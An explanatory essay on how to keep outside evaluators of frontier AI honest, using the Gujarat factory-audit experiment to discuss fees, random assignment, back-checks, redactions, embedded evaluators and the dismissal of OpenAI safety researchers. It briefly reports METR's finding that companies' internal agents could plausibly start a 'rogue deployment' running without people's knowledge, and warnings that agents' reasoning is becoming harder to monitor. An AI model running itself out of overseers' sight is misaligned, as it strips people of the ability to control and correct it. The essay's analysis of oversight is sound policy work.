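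The usual system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 per audit on average, so some auditors were probably making up measurements.

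The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
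| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits ("back-checks") |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the back-checks |

Under the usual system, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because a very clean result would have attracted attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of all reports.

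The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a factory in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid them. The result was therefore not due to more honest auditors signing up for the new system.

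Every factory in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Back-checks alone would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. They also have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped. A reform that copied only the central pool might achieve much less than the 80% improvement.

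### When honesty pays

A simple calculation shows why the back-checks matter. Suppose an auditor gains *G* by shading a report (making it more favourable than the facts justify) and loses *L* if a back-check exposes her. If back-checks cover a share *p* of reports and always detect shading, honesty pays when *pL* is greater than *G*, or

*L* > *G*/*p*.

With back-checks on 20% of reports, the loss from exposure must be at least five times the gain to deter an auditor from shading a report. If a factory offers an extra 10,000 rupees for a good report, the auditor must expect exposure to cost her more than 50,000, which is more than the whole fee. A pay cut of 17,500 rupees on one audit would not be enough, but the lower rate applied to all her audits under the new system, and she could also lose future work. If back-checks miss half of the shaded reports they cover, the loss must be ten times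 the gain, and without any checks no penalty would be large enough.

A one-off penalty, such as losing a licence, must be even larger to deter an auditor who shades many reports. If an auditor shades ten reports, back-checks have an 89% chance of exposing at least one, but the auditor gains ten times as much as from shading one. The penalty must therefore exceed about 11 times the gain from a single report.

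An AI evaluator is more likely to be swayed by wanting to keep its access to a company's models than by a bribe. Suppose that access is worth $1 million to the evaluator, and a softened finding has a 2% chance of being exposed. On financial grounds alone, the evaluator would have to stand to lose more than $50 million from exposure to be deterred, and a small nonprofit may not have that much. The chance of exposure may well be that low when the evidence is private, because few outsiders can repeat the work. Evaluators also care about safety and telling the truth, but readers can't check a system that relies on those motives.

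Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several important ways. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but they may honestly disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. The experiment could draw on dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories by cutting off their water or electricity, and had done so to about 10% of them in the year before the study. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but much weaker evidence about how much AI audits would improve.

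Large penalties for an audit firm do not always deter the people who write its reports, who may have their own reasons to please the client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Enron's accounting fraud came to light the next year, and Andersen collapsed after its staff had shredded Enron documents. Andersen earned about $9 billion a year worldwide, so the firm stood to lose far more than it earned from Enron. But the partners who handled the account depended heavily on this one client.

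Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison of the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

### Evaluators who take no fees

An auditor can avoid this problem by refusing the client's money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. It relies on donations. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. In 2024, a philanthropic programme called the Audacious Project committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and RAND (RAND, 2024).

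OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on an assessment's results. Under this policy, an assessor would not lose the current fee over an unfavorable result, but may still worry about losing next year's contract.

Donations can also raise doubts about independence. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports a claim, which Protos did not verify, that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic. Moskovitz has said he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Even if the claim is right, Anthropic could not cut off this money the way a client can stop paying a fee. Evaluators could still reassure readers by disclosing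 any stakes their main donors hold in the companies they assess.

METR's experience shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even if it takes no fees. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot covering February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the models were monitored. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

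The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could leave silently until it approved the release of its private information. It could also remove private information from the report, and METR noted a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

An industry can look safer than it is when companies leave an assessment without public notice. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave unannounced, readers see eight results, one of them bad, and would estimate that 13% of companies have serious problems when the true share is 30%. Requiring evaluators to announce every exit would fix much of this, although some companies might leave for innocent reasons and others might refuse to join.

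METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful writers drop weak claims anyway, so leaving them out would bias the report only if METR applied a lower standard to flattering claims, and readers can't check whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions, and by admitting the pressure it at least tells readers which way any bias is likely to run.

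The same concern affected METR and Redwood Research staff's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and received a more complete set of records only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express, reports that they changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other edits, in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said that a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

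### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

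The companies fear that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch might prevent leaks, but staff would probably speak less freely to evaluators in front of a colleague.

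Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that its earlier contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything and made the contract terms confidential. Clauses like these may help explain why none of the seven outside evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues graded included any information on how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

Anthropic's new system has three tiers of evaluators, according to a Reuters article on NDTV. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to that of employees.

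METR is in the third tier. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

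SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If its findings are unfavourable, Anthropic's right to approve publication will conflict with SecureBio's rule against letting developers conceal them. SecureBio could resolve this by stating in advance that it will tell the public if Anthropic blocks publication. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review.

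OpenAI made agreements with four groups in November. One of them, METR, will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, while another, Goodfire, will help analyse and debug models during training. Goodfire will publish its findings, but ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This is useful safety work, but it resembles consulting more than auditing. If Goodfire later assessed the same models, it would be examining the results of its own advice.

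| Arrangement | Access | Could the company block publication? | Redactions | Payment | Who chose the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Most capable internal models and private information | No, but it could leave silently | Companies could remove their private information | METR took none | Each company chose to take part |
| OpenAI's contracts in 2025 | Early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards | Yes | Part of the approval process | Offered to all assessors | OpenAI |
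| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Yes | Part of the approval process | SecureBio asks some developers to cover its costs | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of risk assessment staff | No | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | METR's policy is to take none | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four agreements in November 2026 | Models, code, data and staff, as each project requires | OpenAI said in October that it does not seek to approve full reports | Confidential information, and evaluators can disclose major redactions | METR's policy is to take none | OpenAI |

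Publication rights improved during 2026, at least for METR, but the companies still decide who examines them. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute is part of the British government and doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still depended on Anthropic for access to the model.

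Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the inspectors' daily work but not their legal position, because a bank can't remove its inspectors, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### An unwelcome report with most of its evidence removed

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, after spending about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates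 the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This is some evidence that METR can publish findings its host would rather not see published, since Amodei had called for the industry to slow down only weeks earlier and Anthropic was about to go public. But investors might well be pleased to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast. The criticism of the risk report is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to see how Anthropic could benefit from it.

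Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration in AI development would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

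His argument may be right, but readers can't judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed. A second evaluator could read the unredacted study and report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary. METR has done this for a developer's own safety document, but nobody appears to have done it for METR.

McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluations that Anthropic promised in September. The embedded teams do not seem to have published a report yet. METR's list of posts up to 5 November contains none from its team at Anthropic, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the study of Anthropic's progress. The first embedded reports will show whether the right to dispute redactions makes much difference.

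### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

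Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The fired researchers wrote in an open letter that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

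OpenAI, however, says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It says the investigation also uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes, but has not said what this was because it generally keeps employment matters private (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

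Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't properly publish, but a company that wanted to punish staff for candour could claim the same. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

Many employees will say as little as possible to an evaluator if they can't tell which conversations are safe. Written rules could help, for example by stating that employees may answer any question from an embedded evaluator and that the evaluator is responsible for keeping the answers confidential. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter that also calls for protection from retaliation.

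### Pooled funds, assignment and rotation

The simplest way to copy part of the Gujarat system would be for AI companies to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. At a rate of 0.02%, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would contribute $4 million a year, enough for about four level 2 audits at the price Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated. But if the companies controlled the fund, evaluators would still have to please them. METR's pilot suggests that a fund would not be enough even if someone else controlled it, because METR took no fees and still worried about its relationships with AI companies.

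Evaluators would have less to fear if a company could not dismiss them. A public authority could assign them, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and the European Commission can already appoint its own experts. Choosing at random would be hard because so few groups are qualified, especially since an evaluator with expertise in biology may know little about cybersecurity. The authority could instead choose from a short list for each type of risk and let the company reject one name for a published reason. Even without a new law, a company could sign a contract that guarantees an evaluator access for a fixed period, such as two years, whatever the evaluator reports.

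Assigning evaluators to companies would conflict with the proposal to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. If the restriction applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each new developer would need a separate qualified group. Applying the restriction only to individuals would still make leaks less likely, without using up the supply of evaluators so quickly.

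That supply is already short. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If METR still has the 21 to 50 staff that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in January 2026, its six people at Anthropic are 12% to 29% of its staff. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of a staff of 15 to 20. Both organisations may have grown since then, but a small evaluator that commits so many people to one company has a lot to lose if the company ends the project early.

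Mandatory rotation would keep evaluators from becoming too close to one company. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported it for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation probably does little if the company still chooses the replacement. Rotation also wastes expertise, especially when terms are short. A team that needs four months to learn how a developer works would spend a third of a one-year term learning, but only 11% of a three-year term. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during its 11 weeks there, which suggests that very short terms would produce poor work.

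Cooling-off periods apply to people who move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and such experience helps an evaluator know where to look. But a researcher who hopes to join a company next year may hesitate to criticise it. A general ban on moving would exclude many of the few people who can do this work. California's rule is narrower. It bars people for 12 months from auditing their own work at a former employer, so a former OpenAI engineer could examine Anthropic immediately. The rule doesn't cover evaluators who leave to join a company they have just examined, and a similar 12-month wait for them would be a small burden.

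Back-checks are in one respect easier to do on AI models than on factories. In Gujarat, the typical back-check was ten days after the audit, so a factory's pollution could have changed in between. A saved version of an AI model doesn't change, so a second team can repeat the tests with the same settings. A fund or public authority could have a second team repeat a random 20% of each evaluator's tests and publish any large differences. The second team would also need access to the model, so the company would have to agree to provide it before knowing the first team's results.
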